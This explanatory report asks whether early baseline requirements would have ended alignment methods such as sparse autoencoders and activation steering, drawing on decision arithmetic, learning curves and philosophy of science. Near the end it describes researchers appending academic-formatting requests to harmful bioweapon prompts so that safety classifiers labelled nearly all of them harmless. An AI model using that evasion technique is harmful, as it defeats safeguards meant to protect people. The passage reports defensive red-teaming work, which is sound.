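# Whether early baseline requirements would have killed alignment methods that later proved valuable

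## Sparse autoencoders, steering and the baselines in dispute

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks a language model's internal state into pieces that a person can sometimes name. Activation steering changes that state while the model runs in order to change its output. Alignment researchers put a great deal of effort into both techniques in 2023 and 2024. In early 2025, several groups compared them with much simpler methods on the same tasks, and the simpler methods mostly did better.

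A baseline is a method that is simpler or takes fewer resources than a new one, and researchers run it on the same task to see whether the new method is worth having. Such comparisons are routine in machine learning but came late to this young field. Requiring them in 2023 might have saved a year or two of misdirected work, or it might have led researchers to abandon tools that were useful for tasks the comparisons didn't cover.

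The research went ahead in 2023 without baseline requirements, and nobody can rerun it with them, so all the evidence about their effect is indirect. The later comparisons also depend on what the unrestricted research produced. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a large steering comparison, took its 500 test concepts from the labels on a public set of SAEs and used a language model that OpenAI released in July 2024 to write the test material. Neither the labels nor the model was available in 2023, so a researcher could not have run that exact test then.

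### What goes on inside the model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, each of which does arithmetic on it and passes the result to the next. The numbers partway through are the model's activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) studied two small models that had 512 or 1,024 activations per token at any given layer. Such a list defines an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. Most work in this area assumes, with a fair amount of evidence, that concepts correspond to directions in the space. On this assumption, the further the arrow extends in the direction for "French", the more strongly the model represents that concept.

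Examining individual units, or neurons, one at a time mostly fails to reveal the concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of neuron activations, and these directions overlap slightly. The overlap causes little interference because any one passage involves only a few concepts. If that is right, finding the concepts means finding directions that nobody knows in advance.

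### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a second neural network, which researchers train on the activations of the first. It has two halves. The encoder takes an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ and computes a much longer list of numbers from it:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

ReLU simply replaces negative numbers with zero. Each $i$ is one item in the SAE's dictionary, and the name for such an item is a latent (some authors say "feature"); $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is how active that latent is on this token. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector by adding up the directions $\mathbf{d}_i$ that belong to the active latents:

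$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Training adjusts the weights, the biases and the directions so as to make the following quantity small, on average, over a huge number of activation vectors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases with latent activity. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that an SAE without the penalty could reproduce its input without separating anything out, while too large a $\lambda$ loses information and makes the reconstruction worse. With a $\lambda$ between these extremes, each activation vector becomes a sum of a few items from a very large dictionary.

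In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they never activated on a sample of ten million tokens.

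Training does not label the latents. Afterwards, a person or (usually) another language model reads the passages on which a latent is most active and writes a description. Cunningham and colleagues tested such descriptions by having a language model use them to predict the latent's activity on other text, then scored them by the correlation between predicted and actual activity. The first five latents in one of their dictionaries scored between −0.11 and 0.57, so the match between latent and concept can range from useless to decent. Some latents seem to match a single concept very closely. One that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet is most active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and on practically nothing else.

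A low loss means only that the SAE rebuilds activations well from few latents. It doesn't show whether anyone understands the model better as a result, and Bricken and colleagues reported that they had looked for a metric of success and found nothing satisfactory. A comparison on an outside task is the natural way to fill that gap, but the result depends heavily on which task is chosen.

### The simple alternatives

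A linear probe is a classifier for one concept. The researcher picks the concept, collects texts that contain it and texts that don't, runs the model on all of them, and fits a direction $\mathbf{w}$ so that

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}}}$$

comes out near 1 for activation vectors $\mathbf{h}$ from the first pile and near 0 for those from the second. That is ordinary logistic regression, and it is cheap. Wu and colleagues used 144 training examples per concept; Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors. The contrast flatters the probe somewhat, since one SAE covers thousands of concepts and a probe covers one, but a user who cares about a single concept will not mind.

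A steering vector is a direction that someone adds to the activations to push the output a certain way. The recipe in Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, needs only two prompts. Run the model on the word "Love" and record the activations at some layer, do the same with "Hate", and subtract. Then, while the model is processing a user's text, add a multiple of the difference at that layer:

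$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} + c\,(\mathbf{h}_{\text{love}} - \mathbf{h}_{\text{hate}})$$

The number $c$ sets the strength. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult and the steered one with a declaration of love. A common variant, difference-in-means, averages the activations over many examples of each kind before subtracting, which makes the vector less dependent on two particular words. An SAE can also supply steering vectors, because a latent's direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ can be added in the same way. Anthropic did something close to this with the Golden Gate Bridge latent, and the resulting chatbot mentioned the bridge in its answers.

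So "steering" covers ways of getting a direction that take a lot of compute and ways that take very little. A steering vector that takes little compute can be the method being tested in one comparison and the baseline in the next. In AxBench, the difference-in-means vector did better than the SAE but worse than prompting.

The prompting baselines in AxBench work through text alone, without reading or changing the model's activations. To steer a model toward a concept, Wu and colleagues had a language model write an instruction to include the concept in the answer, then placed that instruction before the user's request. To detect a concept, they had a language model read the text and rate the concept's presence from 0 to 2.

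Probes, prompts and steering vectors like Turner's all start from a concept the researcher has already named, whereas an SAE produces a dictionary whose entries are named afterwards. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) bases its defence of SAEs on this difference.

### From 2023 to 2026

Turner and colleagues first posted their steering paper in August 2023. Cunningham and colleagues posted their paper on SAEs for small language models in September, and Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published their work on SAEs for a one-layer model on 4 October.

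This first wave did include baselines. Cunningham and colleagues compared their latents with single neurons, random directions, and the components found by two standard statistical methods, principal component analysis and independent component analysis. The latents scored as easier to describe, although their lead shrank in later layers and had almost disappeared by the last. But the field lacked a thorough comparison with probes or prompting on a task that somebody with no interest in interpretability would want done.

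During 2024, researchers working on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) moved on to large models. Templeton and colleagues published their results for Claude 3 Sonnet on 21 May, and by October other groups had trained SAEs for GPT-4, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1.

The negative comparisons came in early 2025. In January, Wu and colleagues reported that prompting beat every existing steering method they tried, and that SAEs were not competitive at steering or detection. In March, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported that SAEs did worse than linear probes at recognising harmful requests in unfamiliar data. The team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority but kept SAEs as a tool, and speculated that the field had over-invested in them.

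As of late 2026 the verdict still stands, with some conditions. In May, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebutted it in *Steering LLMs?*, where SAEs came close to LoRA, a low-compute form of retraining, on the AxBench steering test once a supervised procedure chose and labelled the latents. In October, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. They recommend starting with a well-tuned probe when the target is known, and trying direct steering vectors before turning to an SAE when the goal is to control output. They find the case for SAEs stronger where a reusable vocabulary of latents helps people to discover things or to compare answers across many questions.

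### Two kinds of requirement

"Demanding baselines" can mean two different rules. A requirement to report a baseline obliges researchers to run the comparison and publish the result, whatever it is. A requirement to beat a baseline stops work on a method, or denies it funding or publication, unless the method wins. Only the requirement to beat a baseline can by itself cause a false rejection, which is the loss of a method that would have proved valuable had people kept working on it. A reporting requirement can do so indirectly, if readers treat one bad result as conclusive.

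Who makes the rule also matters. A team lead has the most direct power, because they can end a project in an afternoon. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, sets out a rule that the team should start with the simplest methods and design new ones only once the baselines have failed. This is stricter than it may look, because when a baseline works well enough, the team doesn't build a new method that might have worked better.

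A funder acts earlier, before there are any results to judge, so it can only ask for a plan to compare or favour projects that look likely to beat the baselines. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, did some of each in a call for proposals that closed in May 2026, with grants of $300,000 to $1 million. It sought interpretability tools that outperform baselines that have no access to a model's weights, and it ruled out work on SAE training objectives unless the work evaluated the effect on monitoring or steering. Yet it also invited negative results showing that ordinary retraining consistently beats steering methods inspired by interpretability.

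A conference could make either rule a condition of acceptance, but here that would have affected few of the papers. Anthropic published its two SAE papers on its own website, and Smith and colleagues published their negative results as an informal post. The paper by Cunningham and colleagues did go through a conference, in 2024, but it already had baselines, so a rule that only required a baseline would not have changed it. To make any difference, the rule would have had to specify the baseline, and in 2023 someone would have had to know to choose probes and prompting.

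### Four questions in place of one

Whether early baseline requirements would have killed a valuable method depends on four things: how the method would have done on the test at the time, what people would have done with the result, how valuable the method later proved, and whether someone would have found that value anyway. These factors roughly multiply, so if SAEs would have passed the test, or if people would have ignored a failure, a strict rule would have done little harm however useful SAEs turned out to be.

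The results of 2025 give only a rough indication of what a test in 2023 would have found, because both the methods and the baselines have changed since. Early SAEs were cruder than later ones, so they would probably have lost to probes too. It is harder to say whether steering would have lost to prompting. Peng and colleagues attribute the success of prompting to the training that teaches models to follow instructions, and many models that researchers used in 2023 had little or none of it. The October 2024 revision of the paper by Turner and colleagues includes a toxicity test on one of them, OPT. The unmodified model scored 0.134. A prompting baseline raised toxicity to 0.200, while steering lowered it to 0.112. This is one task with one old model, but it suggests that steering could have beaten prompting in an early comparison.

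Losing to a baseline would not necessarily have ended work on the method. Smith and colleagues called their own probing results disheartening but not enough to change course, and changed course only because other groups had found similar results on other tasks. Jørgensen and Hansen responded to a published loss to baselines by developing a better way to choose latents. But they were all reacting in 2025 and 2026, when the method already had public tools and hundreds of papers. A researcher with a month-old idea and one bad result has much less reason to persist.

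The value of SAEs is hard to judge because it may not lie in the task on which they lost. Smith and colleagues found that SAEs were poor detectors of harmful requests, but by examining the latents they quickly noticed that the harmful and harmless prompts in their data differed in irrelevant formatting, such as whether they ended in a bracket. A probe could have learned that difference instead of the harm. They cleaned the data, which if anything helped the probes. Detection accuracy does not measure how useful SAEs were in finding this flaw.

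The same researchers, however, thought they could plausibly have found the flaw without SAEs, given more time. SAEs might also have been developed anyway. Their mathematics, sparse dictionary learning, dates from the 1990s, and Bricken and colleagues noted that other researchers had taken up SAEs independently, prompted by the same earlier paper on superposition. With several groups working on the idea, a team lead who dropped it in 2023 would have delayed it by months at most, but a rule shared by every funder and employer would have left no other group to pick it up.

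## What theory says about early tests that discard methods

Dropping every method that loses to a baseline saves the effort that would have gone into bad methods, but it also discards good methods that happened to fail. Part of this tradeoff can be calculated, and the example below does so for an imaginary field with invented numbers.

### Twenty methods, four of them valuable

The field has 20 candidate methods. Four are valuable, 16 are worthless, and nobody knows which are which. Pursuing a method to the end takes 10 researcher-years, while an early comparison with a baseline takes half a researcher-year. Each valuable method yields a benefit V, also measured in researcher-years, so V = 60 means the method is worth 60 years of one person's work. The early test passes half of the valuable methods and a quarter of the worthless ones.

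If the field skips the test and pursues every method, it uses 200 researcher-years and gets all four valuable methods, for a net benefit of 4V − 200.

The 20 tests take 10 researcher-years. If the requirement stops every method that fails, two valuable and four worthless methods remain, and pursuing those six takes another 60 researcher-years. The net benefit is 2V − 70.

The field could instead give each of the 14 failed methods two more years of work and then another test. (Some teams do something similar, called time-boxed exploration.) This second round takes 14 × 2.5 = 35 researcher-years. Suppose one of the two valuable methods that failed the first test passes the second, as does one of the twelve worthless ones. Finishing these two methods takes 8 more researcher-years each. The total is then 70 + 35 + 16 = 121 researcher-years for three valuable methods, so the net benefit is 3V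 − 121.

| Rule | Valuable methods kept | Net benefit | V = 40 | V = 65 | V = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursue everything | 4 | 4V − 200 | −40 | 60 | 200 |
| Stop every failure | 2 | 2V − 70 | 10 | 60 | 130 |
| Second chance | 3 | 3V − 121 | −1 | 74 | 179 |

Second chances beat stopping every failure when 3V − 121 exceeds 2V − 70, or when V is above 51. Pursuing everything beats second chances when 4V − 200 exceeds 3V − 121, or when V is above 79. Between 51 and 79, second chances are the best of the three rules. Each threshold is the number of extra researcher-years needed to recover one more valuable method. The third takes an extra 51, and the fourth takes another 79 because the field also has to finish eleven worthless methods.

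The window between the limits is sensitive to the assumptions. If the second chance lasts three years and the test results stay the same, the window shrinks to between 63 and 67, and with four years it disappears. If only two of the 20 methods are valuable and the tests pass the same proportions as before, the limits rise to about 99 and 172, so rarer successes have to be worth much more to justify waiting for them. The quality of the second test matters most. If it recovers neither of the valuable methods that failed the first test, the extra years are wasted. If it recovers both, second chances are the best rule at any V for which the field can break even.

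All this assumes that the field has only 20 ideas. Suppose instead that it has 200 researcher-years and an unlimited supply of equally promising ideas. Stopping every method that fails the test takes 35 researcher-years per valuable method, compared with about 40 with second chances and 50 for pursuing everything. The field then gets nearly six valuable methods under the strict rule, about five with second chances and four with no test, so the strict rule does best whatever V is. Continuing to work on methods that fail the test makes sense when good ideas are scarcer than people to work on them. It isn't obvious which was scarcer in alignment research in 2023.

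A requirement only to report the baseline seems a small burden by comparison. The tests take 10 researcher-years, and if everyone continues regardless of the results, the field's net gain is 4V − 210. The requirement saves at least as much time as the tests take once the published results persuade people to drop one worthless method at the start.

### Learning curves that cross

A fair test could fail half of the valuable methods through bad luck. It could also fail them because methods improve at different speeds, so their ranking depends on when they are compared.

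Machine learning has a well-studied version of this. A learning curve shows how a method's error changes as its training data grow, and a common formula for it is

$$E(n) = a\,n^{-b} + c$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples. The constant $c$ is the error that remains however much data the method gets, $a$ sets how much avoidable error it starts with, and $b$ sets how fast that part shrinks. Take two invented methods, an established one and a new one:

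$$E_{\text{old}}(n) = n^{-0.5} + 0.20 \qquad\qquad E_{\text{new}}(n) = 3\,n^{-0.5} + 0.05$$

With 16 examples, the old method has an error of 45% and the new one 80%. With 100 examples, the new method is still behind, at 35% against 30%. The curves cross at about 178 examples. At 400, the new method has an error of 20% against the old method's 25%, and at 10,000 it has 8% against 21%. Even a fair comparison on fewer than about 178 examples will therefore favor the method that ends up much worse.

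Learning curves also cross in practice. Neural machine translation, for example, overtook an older approach as its training data grew. In *The Shape of Learning Curves*, Viering and Loog (2021) describe a comparison of logistic regression with decision trees, a more complex method. The curves crossed in 15 of 36 cases, with logistic regression doing better on small samples and decision trees on large ones. They add that a crossing can go unnoticed when the available data run out before the curves meet. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (2022) recommends that benchmarks compare methods at several sample sizes, which shows their strengths and weaknesses better than a single ranking.

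Testing at several sizes also reveals trends, but these don't predict very well which method will end up ahead. Between 16 and 100 examples, the new method's error falls by 45 percentage points and the old one's by 15, which might suggest that the new method will soon overtake the old one. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) found in *LCDB 1.1*, a database of learning curves for simple classifiers, that formulas fitted to the early part of a curve often do no better than picking whichever method was ahead at the last measurement. About 14% of the curves also broke the usual assumption of steady improvement with diminishing returns. Some got worse with more data, and a few improved suddenly.

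For a research method, $n$ would have to stand for something like the accumulated work put into it. The analogy is loose, since nobody has shown that this formula describes the progress of research, but one part seems to carry over, which is that a baseline is usually further along its curve than its challenger. In 2023, for example, logistic regression had been in use for decades, while SAEs had been used on language models for months.

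### Algorithms that stop weak candidates early

Computer scientists face the same choice when they tune a model. Training depends on settings called hyperparameters, such as the size of each learning step, and there may be hundreds of combinations to try. Training every combination to the end takes too much computing, which is a reason to abandon the ones that look bad early.

Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, analysed successive halving, an algorithm that splits a total budget equally between rounds. Each round divides its share equally among the surviving candidates, trains them, measures their errors and drops the worse half. With 16 candidates and 64 units of computing, there are four rounds of 16 units each. All 16 candidates get one unit, the best eight get two more, the best four get another four, and the last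 two get another eight. Each finalist receives 15 units in total, whereas an equal split would give every candidate four.

The algorithm comes with a guarantee. Write $\ell_i(t)$ for candidate $i$'s error after $t$ units of training and $\nu_i$ for the value it eventually settles at, with the candidates numbered from best to worst. Let $\gamma(t)$ be a limit on how far any candidate can still be from its final value at time $t$:

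$$|\ell_i(t) - \nu_i| \le \gamma(t)$$

This limit never rises, and it shrinks to zero in the end. Two candidates are certain to be in their final order once $\gamma(t)$ is less than half the gap between their final values, since neither can then move far enough to change places. With $N$ candidates, successive halving finds the best one if the budget $B$ satisfies

$$B > 2\lceil \log_2 N \rceil \max_{i \ge 2}\; i\left(1 + \gamma^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\nu_i - \nu_1}{2}\right)\right)$$

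where $\gamma^{-1}(x)$ is the time by which every candidate is within $x$ of its final value. The more slowly the candidates settle, or the closer together they finish, the bigger the budget has to be.

For the two invented learning curves, with one unit of training per example, the final errors are 0.05 and 0.20, so half the gap is 0.075. The new method comes within 0.075 of its final error at 1,600 examples. The guarantee does not apply before that point, even though the curves cross at 178 examples.

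However, $\gamma$ is unknown. Jamieson and Talwalkar assume only that each candidate's error eventually settles, and they point out that this puts no limit on how long that takes. So nobody can ever use the errors so far to rule out a candidate as the best one. Jamieson and Talwalkar suggest running the algorithm repeatedly and doubling the budget each time, which also lets candidates that lost at a small budget compete again at a larger one.

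A fixed budget can give many candidates a short trial or a few candidates a long one, and the right choice depends on how early good candidates can be told apart from the rest. Because this is unknown, *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) hedges by running successive halving on a range of schedules. In one worked case, the harshest schedule trains 81 settings for one pass through the data, then trains the best 27 up to a total of three passes, the best nine up to nine, the best three up to 27 and the best one up to 81. The most lenient schedule trains five settings for 81 passes each and drops none early. Three more schedules lie between these, and all five use roughly the same amount of computing.

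When Li and colleagues ran the five schedules on a small network that reads handwritten digits, the second harshest did best, and Hyperband, which doesn't require picking a schedule in advance, came close. On two harder image tasks, repeating the harshest schedule beat everything else by a wide margin. Harsh early stopping can evidently work very well when quality shows early. Hyperband takes about five times the work of a single schedule, which is acceptable for an automatic search but rather a lot for a research field.

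Yan and colleagues tested successive halving when early performance is a poor guide to final performance. They ran it on five classifiers whose learning curves rarely cross and on another five whose curves often do. In the first group, it almost always chose one of the two best classifiers. In the second, when the first cut came at 16 training examples, it missed both of the top two about 80% of the time. That is worse than picking at random, which would miss them 60% of the time. Delaying the first cut to 59 examples noticeably improved the results. The second group was deliberately unfavourable, so the 80% figure is not an estimate of the usual failure rate.

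The hyperparameter search algorithms assume that the early and final scores measure the same thing, so the ranking comes out right given enough time. In research, an early test may measure something other than a method's eventual value. Repeating the same detection test later would still miss whatever value SAEs have for discovery.

### Accepting a method and working on it

In 1977 the philosopher of science Larry Laudan distinguished between accepting a theory, which means treating it as true, and pursuing it, which means deciding that it is worth working on. Duerr and Fischer (2025) explain in *Rationally warranted promise* that the two decisions call for different standards. An analogy or a hunch is poor evidence that a theory is true, but it can be a reasonable basis for spending a year on the theory. Two rival theories can both be worth pursuing even though they can't both be true.

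For methods, the distinction is between using a tool and developing it. Linear probes beat SAEs in 2025, which was a good reason to use probes for detecting harmful requests. Whether to keep improving SAEs depends on what they might become and how much work it would take to find out. Under a requirement to beat a baseline, evidence about which tool to use also decides which tools get developed.

According to Laudan, it is rational to pursue a research tradition if its theories are getting better at solving problems faster than those of any rival. This is how *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality* (von Eckardt, 1990) summarises his view before criticising it. In the invented learning curves, this rule would favour the new method at 100 examples, when it was still losing. However, the rule has two obvious difficulties for a young field. A month-old method has no rate of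 progress yet, and somebody must choose which problems count. For example, lowering the reconstruction loss of SAEs might or might not be one of them.

Duerr and Fischer prefer to weigh the expected gain in knowledge against the resources needed to get it, much like the arithmetic of the 20 methods, although they doubt that anyone can usually put numbers on this comparison. They also describe projects that teach something whatever the result. Physicists, for example, expected the Large Hadron Collider to be highly informative whether it found the Higgs boson or ruled it out. The invented example leaves this out by assuming that its 16 worthless methods yield nothing. If a failed method teaches people something about how models work, pursuing it wastes less effort than the example implies.

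Imre Lakatos made the best-known case for patience with new research. He argued that scientists should judge whole research programmes, meaning sequences of theories that share core assumptions, and should not drop a programme because one of its predictions fails. In his radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) said that "one must treat budding programmes leniently" because they may take decades to start producing results. Copernicus's astronomy is an extreme example. It implied that the nearest stars should appear to shift slightly over the year as the Earth goes round the Sun, but instruments weren't good enough to detect the shift until 1838, nearly three centuries after Copernicus published (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Imre Lakatos*, 2016).

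Leniency needs a limit, or no programme would ever end. For Lakatos, a programme is progressive if its successive theories predict new and surprising facts and some of the predictions come true. Halley, for example, used Newton's theory to predict that a comet would return in 72 years, and it did. A programme is degenerating if it makes no new predictions, or if those it makes keep failing, so that its theories change only to accommodate known facts. By this standard, a new way of training SAEs would count for little if it only repaired a known defect. Stronger evidence of progress would be a latent that led a researcher to predict some odd, unsuspected behaviour in a model, which tests then confirmed.

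But degenerating programmes sometimes recover, and Lakatos allowed for this. His friend Paul Feyerabend argued that this created a dilemma. If funders cut off every degenerating programme, they will kill some that would have recovered. If calling a programme degenerating has no consequences, it is hard to tell Lakatos's method from having no rules at all. Lakatos replied that he was offering appraisal and not advice, and that scientists may stick with a degenerating programme provided they admit its failures openly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in an entry revised in June 2026, still treats the dilemma as an open problem for his theory. It also gives the embarrassing example of Peter Urbach, who in 1974, working with Lakatos's encouragement, judged that explaining group differences in IQ scores by environment was a degenerating programme compared with explaining them by heredity.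 Thirteen years later James Flynn reported very large rises in scores between generations of the same populations, which heredity could not explain.

In this report's terms, Lakatos wanted a requirement to report but rejected a requirement to win. He thought scientists had to keep the record public to be honest, but could decide for themselves whether to carry on.

### Communities that agree too early

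But a public record might have its own drawback. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this with computer models of scientific communities. Each simulated scientist chooses between options, such as an established treatment and a new one, without knowing that the new one is slightly better. In each round, the scientists use the option they currently think is best, then revise their beliefs based on their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to.

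Now suppose the new treatment is better, but its first trials go badly by chance. If all the scientists see these results at once, they may all switch to the established treatment. Nobody then collects data on the new one, so the mistake is never corrected. The opposite mistake tends to correct itself, because scientists who wrongly favour a new treatment keep using it and keep seeing disappointing results. When scientists see only a few colleagues' results, some miss the bad news and continue with the new treatment long enough to discover that it is better.

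Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, found that in some circumstances a community is more reliable when its members know less about one another's results, though it takes longer to reach agreement. Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, showed that stubbornness can also make a community more reliable. If the scientists start with extreme beliefs, a few bad results don't change their minds, so each option gets tested properly. But if they are stubborn and also know little about one another's results, the community never settles on an answer.

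This is the strongest theoretical argument against even a simple reporting requirement. Such a rule makes bad early results spread faster, and if every group responds by dropping the method, none is left to discover that the results were misleading. Other groups' disappointing results influenced Google DeepMind's 2025 decision about SAEs in this way.

Researchers have observed part of this mechanism in real people. *Social Centralization and Semantic Collapse* (2020) describes a field experiment, published by Boudreau and Lakhani in 2015, in which 733 programmers competed to develop an algorithm. Those who could see one another's intermediate work converged quickly on the most successful recent approaches, while those who worked without communication tried a much wider range. This confirms that sharing reduces variety, but not that it makes a group miss the best solution.

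Later work weakened the stronger claim. In *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) reran the models with other settings and found that limiting communication helps mainly when the problem is hard, with few scientists, small experiments and only a slight difference between the options. In other cases, sharing more doesn't reduce reliability and gets the community to the answer sooner. They advise against cutting communication because real communities can seldom tell which situation they are in. The more general finding, that a community benefits from trying different options for a while before it settles, holds across many models.

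There may be better ways to keep that variety than withholding results. Wu and O'Connor (2023) compared several in *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* and warned that each can do harm by delaying agreement on a good theory. One of the more practical options they identify is for funders to coordinate who works on what. In a later model by Jingyi Wu, scientists who copied any solution better than their own could do better than those who always copied the best one available, because the community explored more possibilities before settling on one. A funder could act on either idea while publishing every baseline result, for example by continuing to support one or two groups whose method has lost.

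Alignment research in 2023 had few groups, small experiments and noisy measures of success, so it arguably resembled the hard cases in which early agreement is dangerous. But the gaps in the 2025 comparisons were often large, and in these models a large gap is much less likely to mislead people.

### The missing rate of false rejection

Theory cannot establish how often real baseline tests reject valuable methods, and the overall answer depends heavily on that rate. In the invented example, the test rejects half of the valuable methods, and when V exceeds 65, pursuing every method is better than dropping those that fail. If the test rejected only one valuable method in ten, V would have to exceed 285.

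Yan and colleagues could count successive halving's mistakes because they had trained every classifier on the larger samples, including those the algorithm would have dropped. In a research field, once people stop working on a method, they get no further evidence about what it might have become, and the rejected methods on record are mostly ones that somebody later revived. These cases show that false rejections occur, but estimating how often they happen requires a count of all the methods that people dropped, rightly or wrongly.

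A funder could in principle estimate the rate by continuing a random sample of failures to the end. In the invented field, continuing five of the 14 failures would take 50 researcher-years, and the sample would have a 40% chance of containing neither of the two valuable methods.

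## Sparse autoencoders compared with linear probes at detecting known concepts

In the founding SAE papers of 2023, SAEs beat older methods at producing directions that a person or a language model could describe. About a year later, researchers began comparing SAEs with linear probes at detecting concepts chosen in advance, and SAEs lost most of these comparisons. SAEs could therefore have passed or failed a baseline requirement in 2023, depending on which comparison it specified.

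### What SAEs beat in 2023

Cunningham and colleagues also compared their latents with principal components on a simple sentence task. Alice and Bob go to a store, Alice gives a snack to somebody, and the model should supply "Bob". The researchers recorded the latents from a version with Vanessa in Bob's place. Then they ran the original sentence, replaced a few latents with their values from the Vanessa version, and measured how close the model's predictions came to those for Vanessa. They needed fewer latents than principal components, and smaller changes to the activations, to get equally close. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage, so sparsity seems to have helped.

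Bricken and colleagues compared latents with the neurons of their one-layer model. One of them, Adam Jermyn, scored 412 samples of activity from 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The median latent sample scored 12, on a scale where anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he couldn't form a hypothesis about it. In an automated test, Claude wrote descriptions of the latents and neurons, then used them to judge which tokens each one made more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

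Linear probes did not fit these comparisons. A probe is built to detect a named concept, so there is little point in testing whether anyone can work out what it detects. Probes could only have been compared with other methods on how well they detect concepts, and neither paper made that comparison.

Someone could have run such a test at the time. A commenter on the 2025 post by Smith and colleagues recalled comparing probes, difference-in-means and principal components in 2023 at MATS, a research training programme where Hoagy Cunningham was working on SAEs. The group found linear probes excellent at classification, but left SAEs out of the comparison because the method had only just appeared.

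### Calls for a practical test

On 5 May 2024, the interpretability researcher Stephen Casper published ten predictions about what Anthropic's next SAE paper would do. Templeton and colleagues published the paper 16 days later, and Casper (2024), in *EIS XIII*, judged that it had done three of the ten things. For example, it had shown in principle that SAEs could do a useful type of task, but it had not found and removed a harmful behaviour as well as existing methods could.

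Casper had given each of his ten predictions a probability $p$. He awarded the paper $1-p$ points for each thing it did and subtracted $p$ for each thing it didn't, for a total of −0.74. He had expected it to do 3.74 of the ten things, and it did three. The shortfall is modest, and the paper did everything he had thought more likely than not. He objected to the kind of evidence, writing that Anthropic kept presenting hand-picked examples and had not shown that SAEs were competitive with other methods on practical tasks.

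Casper did not think the research was misguided, and he listed several things SAEs might be good for. When a reader asked about the steering examples, he replied that a fair comparison would be awkward because an SAE needs so much computing before anyone can use it, but that baselines were still needed. In October, a forecasting market gave SAEs and similar methods a 63% chance of beating baselines on a practical task within a year. Casper, one of the loudest advocates of baselines, thought the figure was too low.

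That same month, Anthropic published *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, in which Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to separate harmful prompts about biological weapons from harmless ones. Some classifiers took an SAE's latents as input, and others took the raw activations, as an ordinary linear probe does. The training prompts were synthetic.

On the other synthetic sets, the latents did about as well as the raw activations or slightly better, but the raw activations did slightly better on a set of human data. The latents had their clearest advantage on prompts translated into other languages and encodings, such as Korean, Hebrew and base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. On those prompts, the latents had an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the raw activations. AUC is the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen positive example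 a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so a classifier that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

This result was encouraging, but the SAE had an advantage that a general-purpose SAE would not have, because the researchers had trained it on a mix heavy in biology text (90% for the 0.96 result). They asked readers to treat the work like remarks at a lab meeting, and they called raw activations "a strong baseline" that might be preferable wherever accuracy mattered most.

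The latents also helped the researchers find a weakness in the raw-activation classifier that a simple inspection of that classifier missed. One latent that responded to instructions about academic formatting counted strongly towards "harmless", so the researchers wrote three endings that asked for things like an abstract or 2,000 words with references, and added each ending to 300 harmful prompts. Both classifiers labelled nearly all of the 900 resulting prompts harmless, including the raw-activation classifier, which had never used the SAE. When the researchers built endings from the raw-activation classifier's most influential activations instead, they got polite phrases thanking the reader in advance, which rarely worked.

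### An advantage that faded

Anthropic had used one classification task. Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels tried more than 60 in a two-week research sprint and posted their findings under a title that ended "Absolutely something!" The tasks included spotting spam, telling ChatGPT's writing from a person's, and identifying the gender of historical figures. For each task, they fitted a logistic regression to the 100 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes. They compared it with the best of five ordinary classifiers on the raw activations.

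The SAE probes won 27% of the comparisons across datasets and training sizes, and 35% of those with fewer than 34 training examples. They did better when the researchers deliberately flipped training labels. With 30% of the labels flipped, SAE probes beat logistic regression on more than 40% of the datasets, and with more labels flipped, they beat it on more than 60%. Kantamneni and Engels concluded that SAE probes were a useful addition to the methods practitioners already use.

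But a count of wins doesn't show that the addition is useful, because practitioners have to choose a method before they see how it does on new data. A method that sometimes wins doesn't help them if they can't tell when it will. The post also chose one SAE out of several by looking at results on the test data, which nobody could do in practice.

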